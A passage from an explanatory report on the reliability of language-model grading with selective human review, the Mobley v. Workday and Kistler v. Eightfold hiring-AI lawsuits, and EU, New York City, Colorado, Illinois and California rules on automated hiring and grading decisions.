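An institution can test its reviewers by planting errors, as the Greek experiment did and as programmers do to check a set of unit tests. Suppose an exam board puts 20 scripts with deliberately wrong marks among those its examiners review, and they correct 12, or 60%. If the examiners also correct 60 genuine errors, the model probably made about 60 / 0.6 = 100 errors, of which about 40 remain. This assumes that planted errors are as easy to spot as genuine ones. Without such a test, the board could not tell whether examiners rarely change marks because the model is excellent or because they have stopped paying attention. The board would have to restore the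 right marks on the planted scripts before issuing results.

### Sending uncertain answers to a person

Reviewing only the answers on which the model seems unsure would save far more time. *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (Korthals, Akrong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the work of 46 students in a programming course for psychologists at the University of Amsterdam. The course had 130 coding exercises and open questions, each scored from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Four of the researchers marked the answers independently, though one marked only two of the five assignments. The most common human score counted as correct.

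Each model scored every answer 20 times. The most frequent score became the provisional mark, and the share of runs that gave it became the model's certainty. For example, if 13 of the 20 runs score an answer 0.75, the certainty is 65%. The researchers used the first assignment to set the threshold at 70%, so this answer would go to a person. They tested the method on the other four assignments.

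Using three small OpenAI models together, the method graded an estimated 93% of answers correctly, within the human graders' range of 91% to 95%. It cut human marking time by 26% to 58% in most cases. Single models saved more time but graded only 78% to 89% of answers correctly, because they gave many wrong scores with high certainty and nobody reviewed those scores.

In another test, the researchers ran GPT-5 and two other models seven times each. They counted how many students' course grades fell within the range that the human markers would have given.

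| Method | Course grades within the human range | Human marking time saved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone, majority vote | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-5 alone, uncertain answers reviewed | 87% | about 93% |
| Three models, majority vote | 24% | 100% |
| Three models, uncertain answers reviewed | 96% | about 40% |

Adding the two weaker models made the majority vote much less accurate, but it improved the human review. When their marks differed from GPT-5's, the answer went to a person, who could catch some errors that GPT-5 had made in nearly every run. A weak model can therefore help identify answers that need human review, even if its marks shouldn't count towards the final one. Some of the improvement came from people marking more of the answers.

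Korthals and colleagues suggest that large reasoning models such as GPT-5 might make human review unnecessary. That is plausible for short answers with a detailed rubric, and GPT-5's course grades were never more than 0.6 points outside the human range on a ten-point scale. It is less plausible for long essays, given the UK undergraduate marks.

The study probably overstates what human review would achieve in practice, because nobody reviewed the uncertain answers. The researchers replaced each uncertain score with one that a human grader had already given without seeing the model's. A real reviewer might see the model's score and stay close to it. The replacement scores also came from the same graders whose most common score was used as the correct score, which makes the method look more accurate.

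As in Brussels, a model can make the same error in every run. In the Amsterdam course, a rubric told the grader to deduct a point if students did not "explicitly" mention division by zero. GPT-4o often penalised students who had written that you cannot divide by 0, and it misgraded 45% of the answers to that question. Running the model 20 times would not have fixed this, because it would have received the same rubric each time. After the researchers reworded the rubric, the newer models misgraded 14%.

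Such confident errors can outnumber the uncertain ones. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models judge whether students' science answers met a criterion, running each judgement five times. All five runs agreed in 89.5% of cases, but about a quarter of the majority judgements were wrong. Per 1,000 judgements, that is about 260 errors and about 105 split votes. Even if every split vote was an error, about 155 errors were unanimous, and a reviewer who checked only the split votes would have missed them.

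Asking the models how confident they were worked better than counting votes, but not well enough to automate most of the marking. If a school accepted errors in at most 10% of the judgements it automated, it could have automated between 4% and 31% of all judgements using the larger models' stated confidence, depending on the set of questions, compared with less than 1% using the votes.

A system trained for the task can do better. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) adjusted its model's confidence to match its actual accuracy and sent uncertain answers to people. On three sets of short answers, the system marked 35% to 65% of the work itself, with a QWK of at least 0.80. It also learned from teachers' corrections. If teachers see the system's marks and accept a wrong one, the system may learn it as correct and become more confident in the same mistake.

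A school can set the confidence threshold using answers that people have already marked. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes earlier systems that did this to limit errors. But a threshold that works for one assignment may be too low for the next, as it was for the single models in Amsterdam. Teachers would therefore need to mark a random sample of the answers that the model graded with high confidence in each new assignment, without seeing the model's marks.

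## The lawsuits against Workday and Eightfold

Few job applicants have sued over screening software that they believe rejected them unfairly. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters story, gives two possible reasons: many applicants don't know that an employer used AI, and suing over new technology is complicated. Two American cases are testing whether the company that supplies the software can be held liable. The applicants in *Mobley v. Workday* allege discrimination, while those in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* allege that the company compiled reports on them without telling them. No court has yet found that either company broke the law.

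### A hundred rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. In February 2023 he sued Workday in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Many employers use Workday's software to receive and sort job applications. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarises his allegations. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through the software since 2017 and got none. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job whose requirements he says matched those of the contract work he was already doing there.

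Mobley did not sue any of the employers. They were in many different industries, and what they had in common was Workday's software.

A hundred rejections are weaker evidence of discrimination than they may seem. If an applicant has a 5% chance of passing each screening, the chance of failing 100 times in a row is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the chance of passing is 2%, it is about 13%, so many people would be rejected 100 times in a row without any discrimination. A rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests that no person read the application, but a simple rule set by the employer could also have produced it. Workday has since argued that Mobley and others who joined him did not meet the minimum requirements for every job, and that they got some interviews or offers.

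Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because it lacked detail, but let him file another, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* In July 2024 she allowed much of the second complaint to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they make a plausible case.

### How a software company can be an employer's agent

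The federal laws against discrimination at work apply mainly to employers, but they define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Lin held that a vendor becomes such an agent if employers delegate to it a task they would traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. In her view, it doesn't matter whether the vendor uses people or software to do it.

She illustrated the limit with an example. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and discards everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet program is not liable, because the program has no part in choosing whom to hire. But Workday's tools allegedly take part in that choice by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

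Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer accepted that employers would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be. This is a good argument for holding vendors responsible, since an employer usually cannot inspect the model it rents.

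That secrecy also complicates the agency theory, because an agent normally works under someone else's control. Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that a right to control is enough, even if the employer hardly ever uses it. Employers can switch off a feature, overrule a result or end the contract. Workday's main public defence is that its customers keep full control of hiring. If Chang is right, that control helps make Workday their agent, although it may still help Workday argue that its tools did not cause the rejections.

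### What Workday's tools do

Candidate Skills Match uses AI to find the skills in a job posting and in an application, then tells the employer whether the match is strong, good, fair or low. Two other features come from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024. Spotlight measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to consider, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Employers choose whether to switch these features on.

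Mobley also objects to Workday Assessment Connector, a feature he says can learn an employer's prejudices from its past choices. Workday says it only connects employers to other companies' AI.

Lin's main rulings do not identify the type of model behind any of these tools. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's review, notes that the court mostly refers to an "AI recommendation system" without defining it. The age claim goes back to September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, so older technology probably screened many of the applicants. The case therefore gives little evidence of how language models treat applicants. But Lin's reasoning about agents would apply equally to a language model, because it depends on the task the employer hands over.

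### What each side has to prove

Lin dismissed the claim that Workday discriminated on purpose, because Mobley had no facts to suggest that it did. Mobley can ask to bring the claim back if he finds some. The case now depends on disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms one group more than others even if nobody intends it.

The applicants have to show a significant difference between groups, identify the specific practice they blame for it, and prove that the practice caused it. Suppose 1,000 people over 40 and 1,000 younger people apply for similar jobs, and 200 of the older group and 300 of the younger get interviews. The older applicants' success rate is two-thirds of the younger applicants', and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a million. That would be enough to show a significant difference. But if the employers also rejected everyone without a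 recent degree, that rule might explain the gap, and the applicants would still have to show that Workday's AI contributed to it.

If the applicants succeed, the defendant can still win by justifying the practice. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race and sex, it must prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. A warehouse could probably justify requiring forklift drivers to have a licence, even if fewer women than men have one. The applicants can then still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have worked as well and done less harm.

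The age law is easier on defendants, who only have to prove that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Workday would presumably say that skills are such a factor. It might then need evidence that the match scores measure relevant skills, and few vendors have published that kind of evidence.

### The age collective and its missing data

In May 2025, Lin let the age claim go forward on behalf of applicants across the country. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over whose applications Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The result must also have reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection. A "low" skills match could count, but Lin left the parties to work out whether a "fair" or "good" match would.

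This type of case, called a collective action, includes only people who choose to join. Lin's preliminary approval allowed people who might be eligible to be notified of the case. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period, so hundreds of millions of people might join. Lin answered that an allegation of widespread discrimination is no reason to keep people from hearing about it. More than 15,000 people have joined.

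On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the collective. It also asked her to reject the applicants' request for nationwide class actions over race, sex, age and disability, which could cover millions of people without each having to sign up. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000.

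The résumé experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues showed that a recommendation can cause a rejection even if a person makes the final choice, so the argument about recruiters is weaker than it looks.

Workday's better argument is that the applicants describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This undermines Mobley's original inference, because the features cannot explain rejections by employers that never used them. But it doesn't show that the features are fair, because people join a lawsuit about rejections after being rejected, and their accounts would sound alike whether or not the AI had made things worse. A proper test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer.

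The applicants do not have the data for this test. According to Workday, the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the records they obtained do not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains that the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. The data belongs to the employers, and Workday's contracts prevent it from freely opening their accounts.

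The applicants cannot see Workday's own bias tests of Candidate Skills Match either. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects these tests, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. One argument for this rule is that companies might test less if they had to give the results to people suing them. But it also means outsiders cannot check Workday's statement to HR Dive that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. Workday also told HR Dive that its technology looks only at job qualifications. The technology could still have a disparate impact, because qualifications can be related to age. For example, a tool that favours recently taught skills could favour younger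 applicants.

In January 2026 a judge questioned whether the applicants' lawyers could handle a class action and said they appeared to have been "asleep at the wheel", according to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Law360's list of its reports on the case. Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on March 9, 2027.

### The 2026 rulings on age and California law

Workday argued that the age law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Lin rejected this in March 2026. Workday had cited federal appeals court decisions from other parts of the country to support its position, so it has a real chance of winning this point on appeal. Its arguments are more respectable than Bussing suggests in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, a commentary on the ruling that calls them "sketchy". In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal before the rest of the case is over.

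On June 22, 2026, Lin ruled that applicants who live outside California can sue Workday under that state's discrimination law. According to Maatman and colleagues in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she reasoned that Workday is based in California and allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from there, so the law would apply to conduct inside the state. She also held that a vendor is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, whether or not the employer is liable. If other judges agree, an applicant in Ohio could sue a California vendor under California law over a job in Texas.

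In the same ruling, Lin allowed a disability claim by a woman who has asthma and has survived cancer. The woman alleges that hiring tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. In March, Lin had dismissed an earlier version of the claim, which did not explain how the software could detect the woman's conditions.

| Question | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Do Workday's tools discriminate? | Undecided |
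| Can a vendor be liable as an employer's agent? | Yes, according to Lin, but the applicants must still prove that Workday acted as one |
| Is Workday an employment agency? | Claim dismissed, because Mobley found the jobs himself |
| Can job applicants bring disparate-impact claims over age? | Yes, according to Lin, but a higher court could disagree |
| Does California law cover applicants elsewhere? | Claims may proceed on the facts alleged |
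| Can applicants over 40 sue together? | Yes for now, with a hearing in March 2027 |
| Did the tools discriminate against Asian Americans? | Claim dismissed because the applicants had not asked permission to add it |

### The federal memo of June 2026

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces discrimination law at work, supported Mobley in court in 2024, but the federal government's position has since changed. In January 2025 the EEOC removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website, and that April an executive order made disparate impact a low priority for federal agencies. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued in a memo that the EEOC's guidelines for enforcing disparate impact conflict with Title VII, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*.

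The memo does not stop private lawsuits, because the Office of Legal Counsel advises the executive branch and its opinions do not bind judges. Chang makes a similar point about the 2025 changes, which affected what agencies do but not the text of Title VII. Congress wrote disparate impact into that text, and only Congress can remove it, though courts can interpret it more narrowly. Defendants will probably try to persuade courts with the memo's arguments.

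Applicants generally have to complain to the EEOC before suing under these federal laws, but they can still sue if it takes no action. They do lose the help of its investigations, in which it can demand hiring records from employers, including the kind of data that Mobley's lawyers lack. State governments may fill some of the gap. In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states declared that disparate impact remains valid and enforceable under both state and federal law. Mobley's side could also fall back on the California claims if federal courts narrow the rule.

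### Kistler and the score as a consumer report

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in a California court in January 2026, is based on consumer reporting law rather than disparate impact. According to Mills, the applicants allege that Eightfold's hiring platform collects information about them from sources such as social media profiles and turns it into a score for employers. They argue that this makes Eightfold a consumer reporting agency under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law best known for regulating credit bureaus. They also rely on a similar California law.

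The federal act covers employment as well as credit. An employer that wants a background check from an outside company must tell the applicant and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must give them a copy and a summary of their rights. Applicants can ask the reporting company for their file and dispute mistakes, which the company must then investigate. If Eightfold's scores are consumer reports, applicants should have had all of these rights. They allege that they had no notice and no way to challenge the scores.

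The applicants suing Eightfold don't need to show that the scores are biased, or even wrong. A company that scores everyone fairly can still break the law by ignoring these procedures. The applicants can make their case with Eightfold's data sources, its contracts and the notices it did or didn't send, without the statistics on thousands of other people that Mobley's lawyers need.

| | Disparate-impact claim | Consumer-report claim |
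|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Success rates of different groups | How the company compiled and supplied the score |
| Score that unjustifiably puts older applicants at a disadvantage | Can be unlawful | Lawful if the company and employer followed the procedures |
| Score based on a wrong fact about one person | Lawful if no protected group does worse | The person can dispute the fact |

The main legal question is whether Eightfold is a company the act covers, meaning one that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. Eightfold could argue that it only provides software with which employers evaluate their own applicants. The outside data matters because a company that gathers information an applicant never sent to the employer looks much more like a background-check firm. Candidate Skills Match compares an application with a job posting, so a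 victory for the applicants in *Kistler* might not extend to it. When Mills wrote in October 2026, the court had not yet said whether it accepted the applicants' theory.

Suppose Eightfold has confused an applicant who has ten years' experience with someone who has two. With the rights the lawsuit seeks, she could see the mistake and dispute it before the employer turned her down. These rights would help her much less if the facts were right but the model had underrated her, because she would have no false statement to correct.

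## What the EU AI Act and US state and city laws require

Mobley and the applicants suing Eightfold went to court after employers turned them down. Several newer laws instead require schools, employers and software companies to act before a decision or soon after it. The most detailed is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, but its main rules on grading and hiring do not apply yet.

### Which systems the AI Act treats as high-risk

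The Act classifies AI systems mainly by their intended use, and Annex III lists the high-risk uses. In education, these include deciding who gets into a school or course, evaluating what students have learned, and watching for cheating in exams. In employment, they include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. A machine-learning essay grader falls under the same rules as a language model. A program that marks practice work to choose a pupil's next exercise does too, although a mistake there does little harm.

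A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it does not materially influence the decision. One example in the Act's introduction is a tool that checks a teacher's finished marks for inconsistencies, which is close to the use of AI that Ofqual supports most. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, and under EU law, profiling includes automated predictions of someone's performance at work. Nearly all résumé screeners that score or rank applicants will therefore be high-risk.

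The EU AI Act places the heaviest duties on a system's "provider", the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. A school or employer that only uses a system is a "deployer". But if a university sets up a general chatbot to mark essays, and the chatbot's maker did not intend it for grading, the university has changed the chatbot's purpose and may count as its provider, with more duties than it expects.

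### What providers and deployers must do

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Reach an "appropriate" level and declare it in the instructions | Use relevant and representative input data, where it controls the data |
| Records | Build in automatic logs and document the system | Keep the logs for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that a person can understand, override or stop it | Assign people with the training and authority to do so |
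| Information | Explain the system's limits to the deployer | Tell students and applicants that it is using the system |
| Explanation | – | On request, explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The Act sets no minimum accuracy. Providers must test their systems against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, but a provider could choose agreement with human markers as the measure, which would not reveal errors that the markers and the model share. Providers of education and employment systems also assess their own compliance, without an outside inspector. Public schools and universities must assess the risks to people's fundamental rights before using a high-risk system, but most private employers don't have to.

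The Act names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system, and requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of this tendency. That requirement is modest, given that in the résumé experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, even participants who called the AI's recommendations poor often followed them. A stronger rule would make employers test their reviewers with planted errors.

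People have the right to an explanation when a decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected applicant could ask what part the model played and what the decision was based on.

### The new date of December 2027

Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force and delayed them to 2 December 2027 for employment and education systems, according to the National Law Review. Applicants probably can't use the right to an explanation before then either, because it depends on the same high-risk classification. Systems already on the market by that date are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities have a separate final deadline.

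*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, points out that the Omnibus did not repeal anything already in force. Since February 2025, the Act has banned systems that infer emotions from people's faces or voices in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidance extends the ban to recruitment. The ban therefore covers an interview system that scores enthusiasm from an applicant's voice, but not one that scores it from a transcript.

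The Omnibus also makes it easier to test for bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it widens the legal basis for using ethnicity data to detect bias. A company needs this data to compare a model's results across ethnic groups, but European privacy law restricts its use. The applicants suing Workday have a similar problem comparing results by age, because the records they obtained do not include it.

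### Decisions that a computer makes alone

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given European applicants some protection since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's introduction mentions online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

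The rule has exceptions for decisions that are based on explicit consent, necessary for a contract, or authorised by national or EU law. Where an employer relies on consent or a contract, applicants can still give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a person to step in.

In the earlier example, the employer's model rejected 9,500 of 10,000 applicants before any recruiter saw them, so those rejections appear to be solely automated. The employer might still qualify for the contract exception, because European regulators' guidelines accept that automatic shortlisting may be necessary when tens of thousands of people apply. It would then need enough staff to respond to any of the 9,500 who asked for human intervention.

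If a recruiter approves each rejection, the employer can argue that the decision was not solely automated. The EU's Court of Justice weakened this argument in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA said that it only calculated the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman could not have got a useful explanation from either company, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Judge Lin worried about a similar gap in responsibility in the Workday case.

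The ruling could make a company that sells applicant scores responsible under Article 22, even if a recruiter confirms every rejection. Its scope is uncertain because, in the SCHUFA case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The ruling may apply less clearly when a recruiter often overrules the software after reading the résumé than when a recruiter follows it nine times in ten.

In a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a company used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that a company could say how different data would have changed the result. For example, an employer could tell an applicant that one more year of experience would have put her on the shortlist. Software can check this by changing the résumé and scoring it again, although it may need to do so several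 times if the model's scores vary between runs.

### New York City's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores, classifies or recommends people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the software, at least ten business days in advance. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

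The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

If a tool selects 57% of the women and 60% of the men, the women's impact ratio is 0.57 / 0.60 = 0.95. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as a warning sign, so this tool passes. But the ratio doesn't reflect how many people applied.

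| Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio | Chance of a gap at least this large by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 570 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 0.95 | about 19% |
| 5,700 of 10,000 | 6,000 of 10,000 | 0.95 | less than 1 in 50,000 |
| 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.60 | about 65% |

The second tool almost certainly treats the two groups differently, and it selects 300 fewer women than men. This does not prove discrimination, because the applicants' qualifications may differ, but an employer should investigate the difference. The third tool fails the guideline, but its gap could easily be due to chance. Small gaps can also compound. Five successive screening stages, each with a ratio of 0.95, give an overall ratio of 0.95⁵, or 0.77, which is below the guideline.

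For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss disparities among the highest scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is 1, meaning the two groups' rates are equal. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 80 of them are men, women are selected at a quarter of the men's rate.

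Local Law 144 does not require employers to meet the four-fifths guideline or any other threshold. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though the ratio would be useful evidence for anyone who sued for discrimination. The audit does not cover age or disability, two of the main issues in the Workday case. It also does not test whether the tool selects good workers. Even a program that picked applicants at random would have an impact ratio close to 1 for every large group.

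Few employers appear to have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not use such tools. The city's rules also cover a tool only if its output replaces human judgement, overrules it or counts for more than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their software meets this test, and outsiders can't easily check.

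The city has not checked much either. A December 2025 audit by New York's state comptroller found that the city agency responsible had received only two complaints. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. A system that depends on complaints is unlikely to work if applicants don't know that software screened them.

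### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024, but it never took effect. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI, run risk-management programmes and assess their systems' impact, according to Davis Polk. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026, while a legal challenge was pending. On May 14 the governor signed a replacement without those duties. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the original was "pretty aggressive".

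The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could still delay it. The law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, education and several other areas. An employer must announce that it uses such a tool. If the decision goes against an applicant, the employer must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language within 30 days.

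The applicant can then correct false personal data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision. The law defines human review unusually well. The reviewer must be trained, have the power to change the result, consider the available primary evidence and not default to the system's output. A reviewer who read only an AI summary of an interview would probably not meet this standard if a transcript was available.

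Two limits weaken these rights. The employer has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a company with thousands of rejected applicants may argue that reviewing them all is not. The right to correct data excludes opinions, predictions and scores. Like the rights sought in the Eightfold case, it helps an applicant whose record contains a false fact, but if the model underrates a correct record, her only remedy is the review.

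The law also exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for human review. This could exempt an AI that interviews applicants and writes reports without scores or recommendations, even if a report leaves out an applicant's best answer.

It is less clear how much the law will help students. It covers "an education opportunity" without defining the term, and it excludes classroom personalisation and routine academic administration. It would probably cover a score that decides admission to a selective programme but not a mark for weekly homework. Schools can also meet many of their duties through existing procedures under the federal student records law. Those procedures let families correct a wrongly recorded grade, but generally not dispute the judgement behind it.

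Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by January 1. His office published a draft in August and a revised one in October, and Byte Back (2026) reports that the August draft proposed standards for material influence and human review. The law gives applicants no new right to sue, though they can still sue under existing discrimination law. In those suits, a court divides the fault between the employer and the software company, and neither can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other.

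### Illinois and California

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars employers from using AI in ways that result in discrimination, even unintentionally, and from using zip codes as a stand-in for a protected characteristic such as race. Employers must also tell applicants and employees when they use AI for decisions such as hiring and promotion. The law doesn't require a bias audit or human review, but people can file a discrimination complaint and eventually sue. An older Illinois law requires employers to get an applicant's consent before using AI to analyse a video interview.

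California regulates AI in hiring through separate civil rights and privacy regulations. The civil rights regulations, which took effect in October 2025, apply the state's ban on discrimination to automated tools and strongly encourage bias audits, according to Fisher Phillips. From January 1, 2027, the privacy regulations will add duties for companies that use automated technology to replace or substantially replace human decisions. These companies will have to give notice, explain on request how the technology works and, in many cases, let people opt out.

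A company need not offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Hiring and admissions decisions are also exempt from the opt-out, but only if the technology works for the company's purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. This condition comes closest to requiring that a screening tool be valid, although the rules set no standard of proof. The rules apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), so they do not cover public schools and universities.

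Senate Bill 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, applies to discipline and dismissal from July 1, 2027, but not to hiring, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in 2025, partly because it overlapped with the privacy regulations.

Under SB 947, an employer may not discipline or dismiss someone solely on the basis of an automated system. If the employer relies mainly on the system, a person must corroborate the result, or the employer may not use it. But the reviewer may use the same data as the system. For example, a school might want to dismiss a teacher because of an automated performance score. If a scheduling error had recorded her as absent, a reviewer who looked only at the same records would confirm the mistake.

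Employees can ask for a description of their own data, but they cannot sue under the new law. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that earlier versions of the bill would have let them sue. State officials and public prosecutors enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. In a case about dismissal, once these enforcers show that the employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules or did not mainly rely on the system. A similar rule would help the applicants suing Workday, because the employers hold most of the evidence.

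### Human decisions, validity and appeals compared

| Law | Must a person decide? | Must anyone show that the tool is valid? | Can the person contest the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (December 2027) | No, but a person must be able to override the system | Partly: providers must test and declare accuracy | Can get an explanation and complain to a regulator |
| GDPR (in force) | Usually, for significant decisions | No specific test | Yes, where an employer relies on consent or a contract |
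| New York City (in force) | No | No, only the ratios between groups | No |
| Colorado (January 2027) | Only on review | No | Yes, where review is commercially reasonable |
| Illinois (in force) | No | No | Through a discrimination complaint |
| California privacy rules (January 2027) | No, but the duties fall away if a person is properly involved | Only to use the hiring and admissions exception | By appeal, if the company offers one instead of an opt-out |
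| California SB 947 (July 2027) | Yes, for discipline and dismissal | No, but a person must corroborate each result the employer mainly relies on | No appeal under this law |

None of these laws is as strict about marking as Ofqual, which requires a human marker even if the AI is more accurate. In American discrimination law, a tool's validity is usually examined only after someone has shown a gap between groups, so a tool that judges everyone equally badly may never have to be shown to be valid.

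No law in the table requires symbolic checks. A company could grade programming tests with a language model alone, without running the programs, and that would not in itself break any of these rules. The AI Act's accuracy testing comes closest to a test against ground truth, but the Act does not specify the correct answers or who should supply them. Its logging rules could still help after an error like the one in Massachusetts. A state could use a good log to see which version of the system scored each essay and when, and so find the affected pupils without waiting for teachers to report them.

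### Are the duties too weak or too expensive?

Critics who find the rules too weak can cite enforcement as evidence. Colorado's legislature gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 for the first year of the new law, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. Until 2030, a company that receives a notice of violation normally has 60 days to fix the problem before the attorney general can sue. In October 2026, EPIC, a privacy group, and two other organisations urged the state to adopt stronger rules. The EU allows much larger fines, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the high-risk duties, but not before December 2027.

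Notices and explanations also do little to improve accuracy, and none of these laws specifically requires employers to have people read a random sample of rejected applications.

Business groups argue that the duties are expensive and that companies have too little time to prepare. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complains that Colorado has published no figures on what its rules will cost. He asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The state has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw objects that the promise is not binding. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to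 protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

The complaint about timing is reasonable, since a company cannot build a review process around rules that may change a few weeks before they apply. Human review can also take a lot of staff time. If 5% of the 9,500 rejected applicants in the earlier example asked for a review and each took 15 minutes, the employer would need about 119 hours, or three working weeks for one full-time employee. Small companies also have fewer vacancies over which to spread the fixed costs of audits and notices.

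Some employers may respond by replacing their models with recruiters who skim résumés. Discrimination law would still apply, but under most of these laws the employer would no longer have to publish an audit, explain the tool's role or offer a review, even if the recruiters made worse decisions than the model. This is a serious objection to rules that apply only to software. It is a weaker argument against testing the software, because nobody knows whether the model or the recruiters treat applicants better without comparing them.
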